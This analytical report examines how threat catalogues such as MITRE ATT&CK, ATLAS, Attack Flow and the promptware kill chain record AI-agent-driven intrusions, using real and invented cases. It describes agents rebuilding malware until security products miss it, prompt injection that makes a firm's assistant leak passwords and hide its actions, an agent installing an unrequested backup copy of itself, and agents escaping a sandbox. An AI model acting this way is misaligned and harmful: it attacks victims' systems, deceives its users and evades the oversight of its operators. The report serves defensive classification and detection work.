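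One of the cases is a Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and considers consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a publicly reported group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected it, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, and the human operator mostly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions. AI sped up a task that this experienced group already knew how to do, which shows that it can help skilled attackers as well as beginners.

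Anthropic also describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One broke into a software provider and, in about 34 hours, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 corporate customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Another affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

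Anthropic presents these criminals as evidence that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Their cases support this only partly, because Anthropic does not establish how skilled each of them was before using Claude. At least one made careless mistakes that AI did not correct. This operator ran a large automated system for finding passwords and other secrets in mobile apps, but left exposed the address of one of its own servers and the login details for another part of the system.

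## What the MITRE catalogue records and leaves out

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign is hard to distinguish from dozens of less dangerous attackers by its ATT&CK techniques alone. Guru and colleagues see this as a gap in the catalogue. They write that ATT&CK has no ID for an agent orchestrating a whole kill chain, deciding to change course during an attack, or directing steps without a person. They also mention an agent's choice of its own targets.

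Adding the missing entries to ATT&CK would solve only part of the problem. ATT&CK sorts techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, but orchestration serves every goal in turn, so it has no obvious place under any single tactic. Even if MITRE gave orchestration its own number, an analyst's list of the techniques used in an attack would still not show who chose each step, the order and speed of the steps, or how many targets the attacker was working on at once.

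Human attackers also orchestrate their intrusions, but ATT&CK did not need a numbered entry for orchestration. Except with worms and other automatic programs, a person always chose the steps and worked at human speed, so there was little to record.

### Two intrusions with the same techniques

Suppose an attacker gets into a company through a flaw in its website, scans the internal network, finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to log in to a database server. The attacker copies customer records and uploads them to a file-sharing service. In one version, a person does all of this by hand over 19 days. In the other, an AI agent does it in three hours, and its operator runs it against 40 companies on the same night.

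| Technique | Person | Agent (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Day 1 | 0:00 |
| Network Service Discovery (T1046) | Day 2 | 0:04 |
| Credentials In Files (T1552.001) | Day 5 | 0:15 |
| Valid Accounts (T1078) | Day 9 | 0:16 |
| Data from Databases (T1213.006) | Day 16 | 0:40 |
| Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Day 19 | 3:00 |

An analyst would record the same six numbers for both intrusions, but the company would need to respond to each intrusion very differently. Suppose an alarm goes off when an unfamiliar program reads the configuration file, and the staff take a day to investigate and change the password. The password no longer works when the human thief tries it four days later, but the agent logs in one minute after reading the file, well before the staff change the password.

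The list also omits the order of the steps. An experienced analyst can often guess the order, because some steps depend on others. A thief cannot copy a database before getting into the network, for example. It is harder to guess which steps were repeated, and the list omits that too. If the database server held a password to another server, which held a password to a third, the thief would find and use passwords several times, but each technique would appear on the list only once. An intrusion that spread to two machines could therefore have the same list as one that spread to twenty.

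The list also would not show the other 39 companies. Analysts at each company would produce the same six numbers, and a combined list for the whole night would contain only those six.

Adding times to the list of techniques would show that the agent was fast, but a script can be just as fast. To tell an agent from a script, an analyst would need to see how the attacker reacted when something failed. The list does not include this, so a login that worked at once looks the same as one that worked on the ninth try after three changes of approach.

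### Why ATT&CK ignores who is attacking

Guru and colleagues object that information is lost when behaviour is sorted into techniques. Yet all 13,873 of their own observations fitted an existing ATT&CK category. The fit was partly built into the method, but it still suggests that attackers with AI mostly do things that ATT&CK already covers. It doesn't show that no information was lost, since the two invented intrusions also fit the categories perfectly.

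A better defence is that ATT&CK leaves out the attacker's nature on purpose. It describes behaviour, so a rule that detects a program reading stored passwords works whether a spy, a worm or an agent started it. MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, the programme of a conference on the catalogue, lists a talk arguing that attackers "largely leverage the same small set of techniques" and have done so for years. In the speaker's view, new technologies and a fascination with novelty create an illusion of change. The intrusions of 2026 mostly support this, since the agents relied on old methods that ordinary security software could sometimes block.

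According to a summary by the security site Hermes Codex, MITRE holds that AI changes the scale and tooling of an attack but not the attacker's goals. This is a good reason to keep the existing tactics, which describe those goals. MITRE's view also partly supports the critics, because scale is one of the things a list of techniques leaves out.

ATT&CK was never meant to measure how dangerous an attacker is. Strom and colleagues warned in 2018 against treating the matrix as a checklist, and an analyst who ranks attackers by counting their techniques is misusing it. GTG-1002's unremarkable list of techniques is therefore a problem for the ranking method, not the catalogue. What the catalogue leaves out still matters, because ATT&CK is the field's "common language" (MITRE, 2026). Companies exchange lists of ATT&CK numbers, which their software can sort and search. Facts without a number end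 up in written descriptions, which some recipients will not read and which different analysts word differently.

Critics also have to explain how a victim would use an entry for orchestration. From inside the network, the invented agent's work looks like a series of logins and file transfers. ATT&CK already has this problem with the preparations for an attack. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), the page on how attackers acquire software tools, notes that much of this happens "outside the visibility of the target organization" and suggests that defenders look for the later stages instead. AI developers could use an entry for orchestration, and so could investigators who recover an attacker's transcripts, but most victims would have to guess whether it applied. That may be a reason for MITRE to word the entry cautiously, but it doesn't justify leaving it out, because ATT&CK already has two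 tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, for work that victims seldom see.

ATT&CK records some sequences. Its detection strategy for malicious email attachments is to look for several events in a row, from the arrival of the email to an outside connection. But that sequence covers only the email and its immediate effects, and doesn't link a password found on one machine to the login on another.

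### How MITRE recorded the 2025 campaign

Campaign entries have more room for this kind of information. Each has a description and a table of techniques, with a sentence or two on how the attacker used each technique. MITRE's *Campaigns* also allows for operations in which several groups play different roles.

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the entry for GTG-1002, is a good test of how much ATT&CK can express. In August 2026, its table of techniques had 26 rows in alphabetical order. Account Discovery came first, although Claude did this after it was inside a network. Exfiltration appeared one row above the exploit that got the attackers in. Anthropic had described the campaign phase by phase, but the table had no place to record that order.

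The entry includes details about the agents' autonomy that a list of techniques would omit. It describes them as working with "minimal human involvement". According to the row on automated collection, Claude gathered and processed data without human direction, while the row on exfiltration records that a person reviewed and approved a summary before the data left. A search by technique number would miss this difference in human involvement, because both numbers also apply to attacks carried out without AI.

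MITRE left out the estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. That was probably wise, because Anthropic never published a breakdown of that figure.

The rows on the scaffold and the agent's memory are the most revealing because these parts linked the stages of the attack. MITRE mentions servers that ran commands, coordinated several tools at once and kept track of the operation between sessions, which fairly describes a scaffold. But it files them under Compromise Infrastructure: Server (T1584.004), a technique meant for attackers who take over somebody else's server. The catalogue therefore lists GTG-1002 among attackers who hijacked a machine to hide behind it.

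Claude's running records of services, passwords and progress appear under Generate Content (T1683), a technique MITRE created mainly for material that deceives people, such as phishing emails and fake job advertisements. Both parts of the system have a technique number, so an analyst could truthfully report that everything in the campaign fitted ATT&CK. But another analyst could not tell from either number that the attackers had a system for passing results from one stage to the next.

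The mapping also depends on who does it. Guru and colleagues list three techniques as signs of how hands-on GTG-1002's use of Claude was: logging in to other machines over SSH (a standard tool for remote control), exploiting services on other machines, and compressing collected data. MITRE's table includes none of them, even though its description of the campaign mentions lateral movement. This is probably because Anthropic's researchers could consult their own records, while MITRE cites only Anthropic's two public reports. Small differences between attackers' lists therefore mean little, since two lists for the same campaign can differ on the techniques that one set of analysts thought most telling.

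MITRE's page for obtaining software tools lists GTG-1002 near the top, directly below the Mexican government campaign. More than 100 other groups, campaigns and malicious programs follow, including spies and criminals who used the same kinds of free tools years before AI agents existed. The page is accurate about all of them, but it also illustrates the critics' point, because nothing about the technique distinguishes the two AI campaigns from the others.

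### What Attack Flow adds

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense runs a separate project, Attack Flow, for recording how the steps of an intrusion connect. An analyst draws the intrusion as a diagram that software can also read. Each action is a box, usually labelled with an ATT&CK technique, and arrows lead from it to the actions it made possible. Other boxes can represent the machines involved or conditions that send the attack down different branches. The Center describes version 4 as a way to turn evidence from an incident into connected flows, add the context people need to act, and explain decisions to technical staff and executives.

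In a flow of the invented intrusion, an arrow would run from the password in the configuration file to the login on the database server. The analyst could add the times, 0:15 and 0:16, to show that a response measured in days is too slow. If the attacker had used one password to find the next, each login would have its own box, and readers could see the chain of machines. A branch from a failed login could show what the attacker tried instead.

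| Information | List of techniques | Campaign entry | Attack Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | No | Only in the description | Yes |
| Time between steps | No | Only in the description | Yes, if the analyst has the times |
| Number of targets | No | Only in the description | By comparing several flows |
| Who chose each step | No | Only in the description | Only if the analyst adds a note |

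Attack Flow therefore supplies the missing information about the order of an attack's steps and most of the missing information about its speed. It helps less with scale, because a single flow usually covers one intrusion. Forty companies could discover that they had the same attacker by comparing their flows, especially if the same branches appeared in all of them within a few hours, but they would have to share the flows first.

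A flow is least useful for showing who made the decisions. The arrow from the password to the login looks the same whether a person, a script or an agent linked the two steps. An analyst can write "chosen by the agent" beside it, but another might write "automated" for the same thing, or for a plain script. Without agreed terms, a search for autonomous attacks across a large collection of flows would be unreliable.

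A flow also takes more work and evidence than a list. To draw an arrow, the analyst needs reason to think that one step led to another, and logs usually show only the order of the steps. Transcripts from an attacker's server are much better, because an agent often writes down why it is taking the next step. The best flows of agent-run attacks will probably come from the few cases in which investigators recover such transcripts.

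### AI in ATT&CK before October 2026

Since 2024, MITRE has had a technique for attackers' use of AI, Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007), which covers gaining access to AI tools. It is useful for counting how common such access has become among attackers, but it does not record what the AI did. Under this technique, the GTG-1002 entry records only that the attackers obtained access to Claude Code to support their intrusions. The same technique would apply to a fraudster who opens a chatbot account to correct the spelling in a phishing email.

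Version 19, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026, added two techniques for particular uses. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* compares the new version with version 18 and gives MITRE's definitions:

- Query Public AI Services, which Hermes Codex lists as T1682, covers asking a publicly available model to gather and analyse public information. Attackers may want to choose targets, learn which technology a company uses, or find embarrassing facts for extortion.
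- Generate Content (T1683) covers producing text, images, audio or video for deception. It has one sub-technique for written material and another for audio and video.

Both mainly describe AI as a tool for research or writing. Query Public AI Services comes closest to describing an AI that chooses targets autonomously, because it mentions identifying organisations to attack. But it covers gathering information, and it applies equally when a person reads the model's suggestions and chooses the target.

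MITRE's Generate Content technique covers material that an attacker writes by hand, pays someone else to produce or makes with an AI tool, so its number alone is not evidence that AI was used. The technique excludes malicious code, which belongs under Develop Capabilities. Writing malware was one of the most common uses of Claude in Anthropic's study, and malware written with Claude gets the same number as malware written by a person. An analyst can add T1588.007 to record that the attacker had AI, but the two numbers together do not establish that the AI wrote the malware.

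The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* confirms that the same release added the entry for GTG-1002, numbered C0062. That entry appeared five and a half months after Anthropic published its report, and the entry for the Mexican campaign appeared about six months after the main technical report. Those are reasonable times for careful work on a reference catalogue, but attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release, so the catalogue will often lag behind the tools defenders face. CrowdStrike's account of Vapor Panda, the most detailed record of agents at work, came out 16 days after version 20.

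### Comparing results across versions

Version 19 also made older studies harder to compare with newer ones, because MITRE split the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers damaging or disabling defences. Anthropic's researchers had used version 18 and found Defense Evasion in 84.4 percent of accounts, more than any other tactic.

Suppose a new set of accounts behaves exactly like the old one, and analysts map it to the new tactics. They might find Stealth in 75 percent of accounts and Defense Impairment in 55 percent. The figure to compare with the old 84.4 percent is the share of accounts that did either. Adding the two percentages gives 130 percent, because many accounts do both, so they show only that the share is between 75 and 100 percent. Researchers would have to go back to the individual accounts to get the exact figure.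 Comparing each percentage separately with 84.4 could wrongly suggest that attackers were making less effort to avoid detection.

The number of tactics an attack is counted as using can also change when the catalogue is revised. GTG-1002 used 13 of the 14 tactics in version 18. If it avoided detection by both hiding its activity and disabling defences, the same behaviour would now count as 14 of 15 tactics.

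The number of techniques is also a poor measure of how attackers are changing. The Enterprise matrix grew from 216 techniques in version 18 to 222 in version 19 and 227 in version 20, according to MITRE. But some entries the changelog lists as additions describe old behaviour. The entry for disabling the Windows event log, for example, cites a 2021 web page whose title gives the technique's earlier number, T1562.002. Anyone following a technique over several years has to check whether its number or place in the matrix has changed.

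### Version 20 and the question of orchestration

MITRE released version 20 on 13 October 2026, four months after Anthropic said it was discussing the catalogue's treatment of AI with MITRE. The release notes announce "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for the Enterprise matrix. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, reports for a Japanese security news site that the additions include two that involve AI:

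- prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read
- the removal of data by AI agents.

In prompt injection, the AI system is the target rather than the attacker. Version 19 had already touched on it in a technique about invisible text characters, which can hide instructions from human readers. The entry on agents removing data could refer to an attacker's own agent or to a company's assistant that an attacker has tricked into sending files out. Either way, it describes the single step of exfiltration, not how that step is linked to earlier ones.

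Neither MITRE's summary of the release nor 三村's report mentions a technique for orchestration. Version 20 may still include one, since both are summaries and the number of Enterprise techniques rose by five, but MITRE would probably have announced an entry that addressed such a public criticism. The release notes show that the Enterprise matrix still has 15 tactics and the same kinds of entries as version 19, such as techniques, groups and campaigns. So even if one of the new techniques concerns orchestration, MITRE has not created the separate category that Guru and colleagues wanted, which would cut across all the tactics and describe how an attacker combined them.

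The new entry for the Mexican campaign is C0064, "AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure", while the 2025 campaign is called "AI-orchestrated". These names follow the titles of the reports that MITRE cites, one by Eyal Sela and the other by Anthropic, who did not use a common standard for autonomy. The attacker in the Mexican campaign had Claude plan intrusions and carry out thousands of commands, so the two campaigns may be closer in autonomy than their names imply.

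## Proposals for recording autonomy

Several groups have proposed ways to record an agent's part in an attack more systematically than by naming campaigns. Some want to describe attackers who use agents, while others are more concerned about attackers who hijack someone else's agent or about agents that act against their own operators.

A hypothetical incident shows what each proposal would add. A criminal gives an AI agent a list of 60 accounting firms and asks it to steal their clients' tax records.

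1. The agent picks a firm whose website advertises an AI assistant that answers customers' emails.
2. The agent sends an email with hidden instructions. The firm's assistant follows them, searches internal documents and replies with a password.
3. The agent tries the password on the file server, which rejects it, and then on the backup server, which accepts it.
4. The agent copies the tax records and writes a summary. The criminal reads the summary and approves the upload.
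5. The agent installs a second copy of its scaffold on the backup server, ready to take over if the first copy stops. Nobody asked it to.

A list of ATT&CK techniques would include the stolen password, the login and the theft, but it would not show that the agent chose the firm and changed its plan at the file server, or that the criminal approved only the upload.

### Anthropic's cross-cutting categories

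Guru and colleagues want MITRE to fill the gaps they found in ATT&CK with "cross-cutting categories" for orchestration, autonomous target selection and decisions that an AI makes during an attack. Analysts could apply these categories to any intrusion, whatever tactics it involved. Someone searching the catalogue could then find every case in which an agent changed its plan during an attack, whether the aim was bank theft or espionage.

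In the invented incident, orchestration fits the first four steps, and the switch to the backup server is clearly a decision the agent made during the attack. Target selection is harder to judge. One analyst might say the agent chose its victim, and another that the criminal chose all 60 and the agent only decided where to start. Guru and colleagues do not define the categories precisely enough to settle this. A stricter definition could count only attacks on targets the operator had not named. That would exclude the accounting firm but include Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents picked for themselves.

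Guru and colleagues describe one of the gaps as execution "with no human intervention". Taken literally, that excludes the invented incident, because the criminal approved the upload. It also excludes the 2025 espionage campaign, the case behind the proposal, because its operators approved several of the most serious steps. A usable category would have to allow for a specified amount of human approval.

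In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was in "active conversations" with MITRE about these changes. MITRE released ATT&CK version 20 in October without adding the categories. Anthropic is developing its own detection signals for behaviour that does not fit the framework well, such as an AI changing the course of an attack. If the talks fail, each AI developer may end up with private terms that other investigators cannot search.

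### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates from 2020 and is organized into tactics and techniques, like ATT&CK. Its July 2026 data contain 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to an ATT&CK tactic (MITRE, 2026). The other two cover gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it.

The shared names can mislead, because MITRE defines most ATLAS tactics in terms of the victim's AI systems. Lateral Movement, which it added in October 2025, means moving through the victim's "AI environment", for example to the place where a company stores its models. Defense Evasion means avoiding security software that uses AI.

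ATLAS has grown quickly to cover agents. In 2025, MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques. They include planting false information in an agent's memory, reading its configuration to learn what tools it has, and making it leak data through an ordinary action such as sending an email. By the spring of 2026, a project with 16 companies had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). ATLAS also moved to monthly releases, which should help it keep up with new tools better than ATT&CK, which is updated less often.

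The project also added a way to filter techniques by maturity. MITRE grades each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, based on the strength of the evidence that it works or that attackers have used it. The grade does not measure autonomy, since a Realized technique may have needed a person at every step.

ATLAS describes the second step of the invented incident well. It has entries for hiding instructions in text that a model will read, using a company's AI to collect passwords from the company's documents, and sending data out through an agent's tools. It adds little about the third and fourth steps, in which the agent logs in to an ordinary server and copies ordinary files. Even for the second step, the entries don't show that the criminal used an agent, because they would be the same if a person had written the email.

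One exception is the ATLAS technique Deploy AI Agent, which PromptRiskDB reproduces. It covers attackers who launch an agent in the victim's environment, set its goals and tools, and perhaps stop it from asking a user for permission. The second copy of the scaffold fits this entry, but the first does not because it ran on the criminal's own computer. The 2025 espionage campaign would not fit either, since the attackers ran Claude Code from their own systems. The entry therefore depends on where an agent runs, which is a poor guide to how much the agent decides.

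When an attacker hijacks a victim's agent, the attack is both on AI and by AI. The hidden instructions could also have told the firm's assistant to check a web page every morning for new orders. MITRE's *AI Agent*, another ATLAS entry, covers this use of a victim's agent as a command channel. According to the same entry, the attacker may also tell the agent not to report its actions to the user. The method is attractive because, according to MITRE's *Local AI Agent*, whoever controls an agent running on a computer gains the agent's access, which may include files, passwords and the ability to run commands.

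To record such a case, an analyst would need ATLAS for how the attacker took over the assistant and ATT&CK for what the assistant then did to the rest of the network. Using ATLAS alone, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision, drew them as flows, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers depend.

### The promptware kill chain

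Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe the hijacking of an AI application as a sequence. They define promptware as text, images or audio that manipulate a language model into behaving like malware. The model has seven stages:

1. Initial Access: the attacker's instructions enter the material the model is working on.
2. Privilege Escalation: the instructions get the model to do something it would normally refuse, which is also called jailbreaking.
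3. Reconnaissance: the instructions make the model find out what data and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later sessions, either in the application's memory or in a document it will read again.
5. Command and Control: the application fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral Movement: the instructions spread to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on Objective: the application steals data, spends money or does other harm.

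Several of these terms mean something different in an ordinary intrusion. Reconnaissance usually comes before the break-in, and privilege usually means what an account may do, whereas here it means which tasks the model will carry out.

In the invented incident, the email's arrival is Initial Access, and sending the password is an Action on Objective. If the assistant had a rule against revealing passwords, overcoming it counts as Privilege Escalation. The incident includes Reconnaissance only if the hidden text told the assistant to look around and take whatever seemed useful, rather than naming the exact document. Of the seven stages, Reconnaissance is the best sign of autonomy, because the hijacked model works out its own next step.

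Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They counted at least 21 that went through four or more stages, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of 15. The 2023 attacks had two or three stages. The first with five, in March 2024, was Morris II, a worm that researchers built to spread through AI email assistants by making them copy its instructions into outgoing messages.

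The growth in stages is weaker evidence about criminals than it looks, since many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations and researchers tend to try what nobody has tried before. It is also weak evidence of autonomy, because a hijacked assistant can pass through five stages while following a script. The paper's table marks Reconnaissance in only one of the 36 cases. In many of the others, according to Brodt and colleagues, the attacker worked out the later steps beforehand for one application.

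### The agent as the adversary

The proposals above assume that a hostile person is involved. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* instead treats the agent as the adversary, much as a company might plan for an employee who turns against it. It borrows ATT&CK's structure and sets out six tactics: Discovery, Defence Evasion, Resource Acquisition, Exfiltration, Replication and Persistence. The worst outcome it describes is an agent that copies itself onto computers nobody monitors.

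The author gives each technique a capability level. "Full" means agents have completed the technique from start to finish, and "Partial" means they have done some of it. "Theoretical" techniques come from the literature, and "Proposed" ones are the author's own suggestions.

This matrix is most useful for the last step of the invented incident, in which the agent installs a spare copy of its scaffold. One analyst might classify this step as Shutdown Resistance, which includes spreading to other machines to survive. Another might choose Dormant Failover Replicas, which covers hidden backups that start when the main copy stops running. The first technique is rated Partial and the second Proposed, so the analysts would also disagree about whether agents had done anything like this before.

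They would also need to judge the agent's aims, because the author defines a rogue agent as one that pursues goals in conflict with its developer's or operator's intent. The agent may have made the spare copy to finish the criminal's job, in which case it was being overzealous on its operator's behalf. The American agencies' definition of a control incident is easier to apply here because it does not depend on motive.

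Some of the ratings rest on evidence about obedient agents. The author rates the exfiltration of an organisation's data as Full and cites the 2025 espionage campaign, describing the theft as free of human oversight. But Claude was following orders, and an operator approved the final choice of data. The case shows that an agent can do most of the work of stealing data, but not that it would do so against its operator's wishes. The author does warn that evaluators have often explicitly told agents to perform the behaviour being tested.

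The proposal also recommends rating agents again after every major model release. At least one entry already looks dated. It lists agents as capable of only the first steps of escaping from a container, a common kind of sandbox, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox completely and reached the internet.

### Scales and incident records

Engineers grade self-driving cars from 0 to 5 by how much the driver still has to do. Investigators have no widely shared equivalent for intrusions, although some already make a simpler distinction. A talk on the programme of MITRE's ATT&CKcon 6.0 is about separating "human-driven adversary actions" from automated malware behaviour when analysts extract techniques from reports.

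An analyst would struggle to assign the invented incident a single grade. It involved about six major decisions: which firms to list, which one to attack, how to get in, where to try the password next, what to upload, and whether to install a spare copy. The agent made four of them, or 67 percent. If the analyst counted every scan, search and login instead, the agent's share would be close to 100 percent. The criminal still decided what to upload, which arguably mattered most to the firm's clients.

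A more informative record would attribute each major decision to a person, an agent, a fixed script, or an unknown source. This would keep the approval of the upload separate from the switch to the backup server, and nobody would have to decide how many small actions equal one large one.

When public incident databases describe the degree of AI control only in prose, a figure can be copied without its qualifications. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6664* (2025), one of 34 reports filed under its entry for the 2025 espionage campaign, is a news article. It says that AI drove 80 to 90 percent of the "attack lifecycle", a broader claim than Anthropic's figure for tactical work. The article also says that people selected the targets, but anyone who copied only the percentage would leave that out.

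### How the proposals compare

A label is worth adding if investigators can find the facts it requires and apply it consistently, and if the information helps somebody. It should also remain useful once attackers routinely use agents.

| Proposal | Can an outside investigator observe it? | Would two analysts agree? | Does it change the response? | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's categories | Rarely, without the attacker's transcripts | Not without definitions | Sometimes, if known early | Less useful as agents spread |
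| ATLAS | Often, if the victim's agent keeps logs | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Promptware kill chain | Often, from the same logs | On some stages | Yes | Yes |
| Loss-of-control matrix | Actions, but not aims | On some techniques | Yes, for the agent's operator | Yes, with new ratings |
| Record of each decision | Rarely, without transcripts | Probably, if "unknown" is allowed | Seldom during an attack | Yes |

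The proposals about hijacked agents do better on the first test because the victim has access to the evidence. The accounting firm can look up what its own assistant read and sent, if someone kept the records. However, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) point out in *ChainWatch* that the MCP standard does not require anyone to log an agent's use of tools.

To label the criminal's agent as autonomous, the firm would need transcripts from a computer it has never seen. Missing transcripts would distort any statistics based on the label. If agents ran 40 of every 100 intrusions and investigators recovered transcripts from a tenth of those, they would label four as autonomous. If they recovered transcripts from a fifth, the count would double to eight even though attackers had changed nothing. Recording the other intrusions as "unknown" would at least stop readers from assuming that a person ran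 them.

Agreement between analysts can also look better than it is when a label is rare. Suppose two analysts review the same 100 intrusions and each call ten autonomous, but only three cases are on both lists. They agree on 86 cases (the three both called autonomous and the 83 neither did). If each had picked ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. MITRE could test draft definitions this way before adding anything. Brodt and colleagues concede that the line between their first two stages is often ill-defined, so analysts would probably disagree there too.

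The accounting firm would respond differently if it knew that an attacker had hijacked the assistant. Changing the stolen password would not be enough, because the attacker could extract the new one with another email. The firm would also have to restrict what the assistant can read and send, and check its memory for leftover instructions.

A stage label could also trigger an automatic response. In the ChainWatch design, software between an agent and its tools assigns a stage to each request, and blocks any request to send data out if the agent read something sensitive in the previous few steps. That rule might have stopped the assistant's reply. But Narayan and colleagues have published only a specification, which they traced through scenarios by hand. They also make reconnaissance the first stage, while Brodt and colleagues make it the third, so "stage 3" means different things in the two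 models.

Knowing that the criminal's agent chose the backup server by itself would help the firm much less, because the records are already gone. It would matter more to the 59 other firms on the list, which might have hours to prepare instead of weeks.

### The case for adding nothing

Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) notes that MITRE catalogues behaviour rather than tools. On this view, an AI agent is a tool, and a label for attackers who use one might be interesting for a few years. Once almost all attackers used agents, the label would do little to distinguish one intrusion from another.

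Analysts can also record autonomy without changing ATT&CK. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, the machine-readable version of the campaign's entry, gives techniques such as Account Discovery a free-text comment and a numerical score, which MITRE has set to 1. A security team could use the comment to describe human involvement and the score to grade it. If MITRE added new categories instead, companies would have to update their software and retrain analysts, and older studies would become harder to compare with newer ones, as happened when MITRE split Defense Evasion in two.

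These are good arguments against a yes-or-no label for AI, but they are less convincing against recording whether the operator or the agent made the main decisions. That will still vary when every attacker has an agent, because some operators will approve each theft and others will leave the agent running for a week. Private notes and scores aren't enough to record this, since a 3 from one company may mean the same as a 1 from another.

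MITRE could add a few optional fields to campaign entries, which would avoid most of the drawbacks of a larger change. It would define a small set of decisions, such as choosing the target, changing course after a failure and approving the theft, and analysts could record who made each one and the evidence for it. Technique numbers would stay the same. For most intrusions, analysts would have to enter "unknown", so for now the fields would mainly serve AI developers and the few investigators who recover an attacker's transcripts.

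## Detecting and containing chained attacks

Defenders have to act on what they can see while an attack is still running, whereas an analyst who records it afterwards can wait for evidence. Usually no single observer sees the whole attack.

| Observer | The agent's instructions and choices | Effects on the victim's network | The attacker's other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hosting the attacker's model | Yes | Only what the tools report back | Often |
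| Victim | No | Yes, if it keeps logs | No |
| Operator of a decoy system | No | On the decoy only | No |
| Researcher who finds an attacker's exposed server | Often | Only what the transcripts contain | Often |

### What a model provider can see and stop

An AI provider's records show which steps the agent took, in what order, and often why. In 2025, Anthropic could see the same group attacking about 30 organisations, while each victim could see only the attack on itself. A provider can also stop all the agents running on an account by banning it, whereas a victim can only remove the attacker from its own network.

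Guru and colleagues name three patterns that Anthropic is developing signals for. The first is multi-step autonomous execution, in which the model carries out a series of actions with little human input. In the second, the model changes course on its own, for example after a login fails. In the third, the model uses tools through MCP servers and similar connections, which is how Claude operated its scanners in the 2025 campaign.

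Honest users produce these patterns too. A programmer might ask an agent to fix a broken program, and the agent might run 50 steps through connected tools and change its approach several times. The signals are therefore useful only alongside evidence of what the agent is doing, such as trying stolen passwords. Guru and colleagues give no error rates for these signals.

Anthropic has also added safeguards to its most capable models that block prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware or exfiltrating data on a large scale, in real time, one request at a time. This is much faster than the ten-day investigation in 2025, but it might not have stopped that campaign, because each small job looked like part of an authorised test. Blocking single requests works best when a request is harmful in any context, and the signals about whole sessions are meant for requests whose harm depends on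 context.

Many requests are useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic routes the riskier ones through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals keep using the models for defensive work. Verification makes it harder to exploit a false claim of bug bounty work, like the one in the Mexican breaches, because the user has to prove that claim outside the conversation. A verified user may still misuse the models or fail to keep the account secure.

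Other providers' safeguards vary widely. OpenAI also looks for malicious users and publishes examples of misuse, while the DeepSeek models popular with ARTEX users seldom refused requests described as penetration testing. An attacker can also split the work between providers, as in the Mexican breaches, so that each provider has a record of only part of the attack.

Having the records does not guarantee that anyone will notice an attack in them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to notice break-ins by agents during their own tests, and finding one malicious customer among millions of ordinary users is probably harder.

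### Attackers who run their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI cannot see what an attacker does with an open-weight model run on a private machine. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the low cost of recent attacks largely to free attack frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller sells access to another provider's model. That provider may still receive the requests, but it will have trouble telling which of the reseller's customers sent them.

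The size of this gap depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate warned that it is no longer safe to assume attackers will be many months behind. It cited research in which cheap open-weight models reproduced many of the software flaws that Claude Mythos had found. Reproducing a known discovery is easier than making it, because the researchers know there is something to find. But most of the intrusions in 2026 relied on old passwords and unpatched software, which an attacker can exploit without the best model.

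Provider safeguards are therefore most effective at delaying attacks that need the strongest models, and much less effective against an ARTEX user with a downloaded model and a list of poorly protected companies.

Outside researchers can recover some of the lost visibility. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for security problems, now checks daily for publicly exposed copies of 15 attack frameworks, according to its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). Such scans can find a framework whichever model it uses, but they miss attackers who keep their control panels private.

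### Speed as a warning sign

In its alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, CISA tells organisations to look for high-volume bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. The September attack on the Dutch institute DIVD, which involved more than 450,000 requests, would fit the first of these signs.

The NCSC considers the current frameworks noisy and easy to detect, as Martin reports, though it warns that later ones may be designed for stealth. Detection helps only if somebody responds in time, and DIVD's attacker had full control of a system within 12 minutes, less time than many security teams would need to read an alert and find the right person to call.

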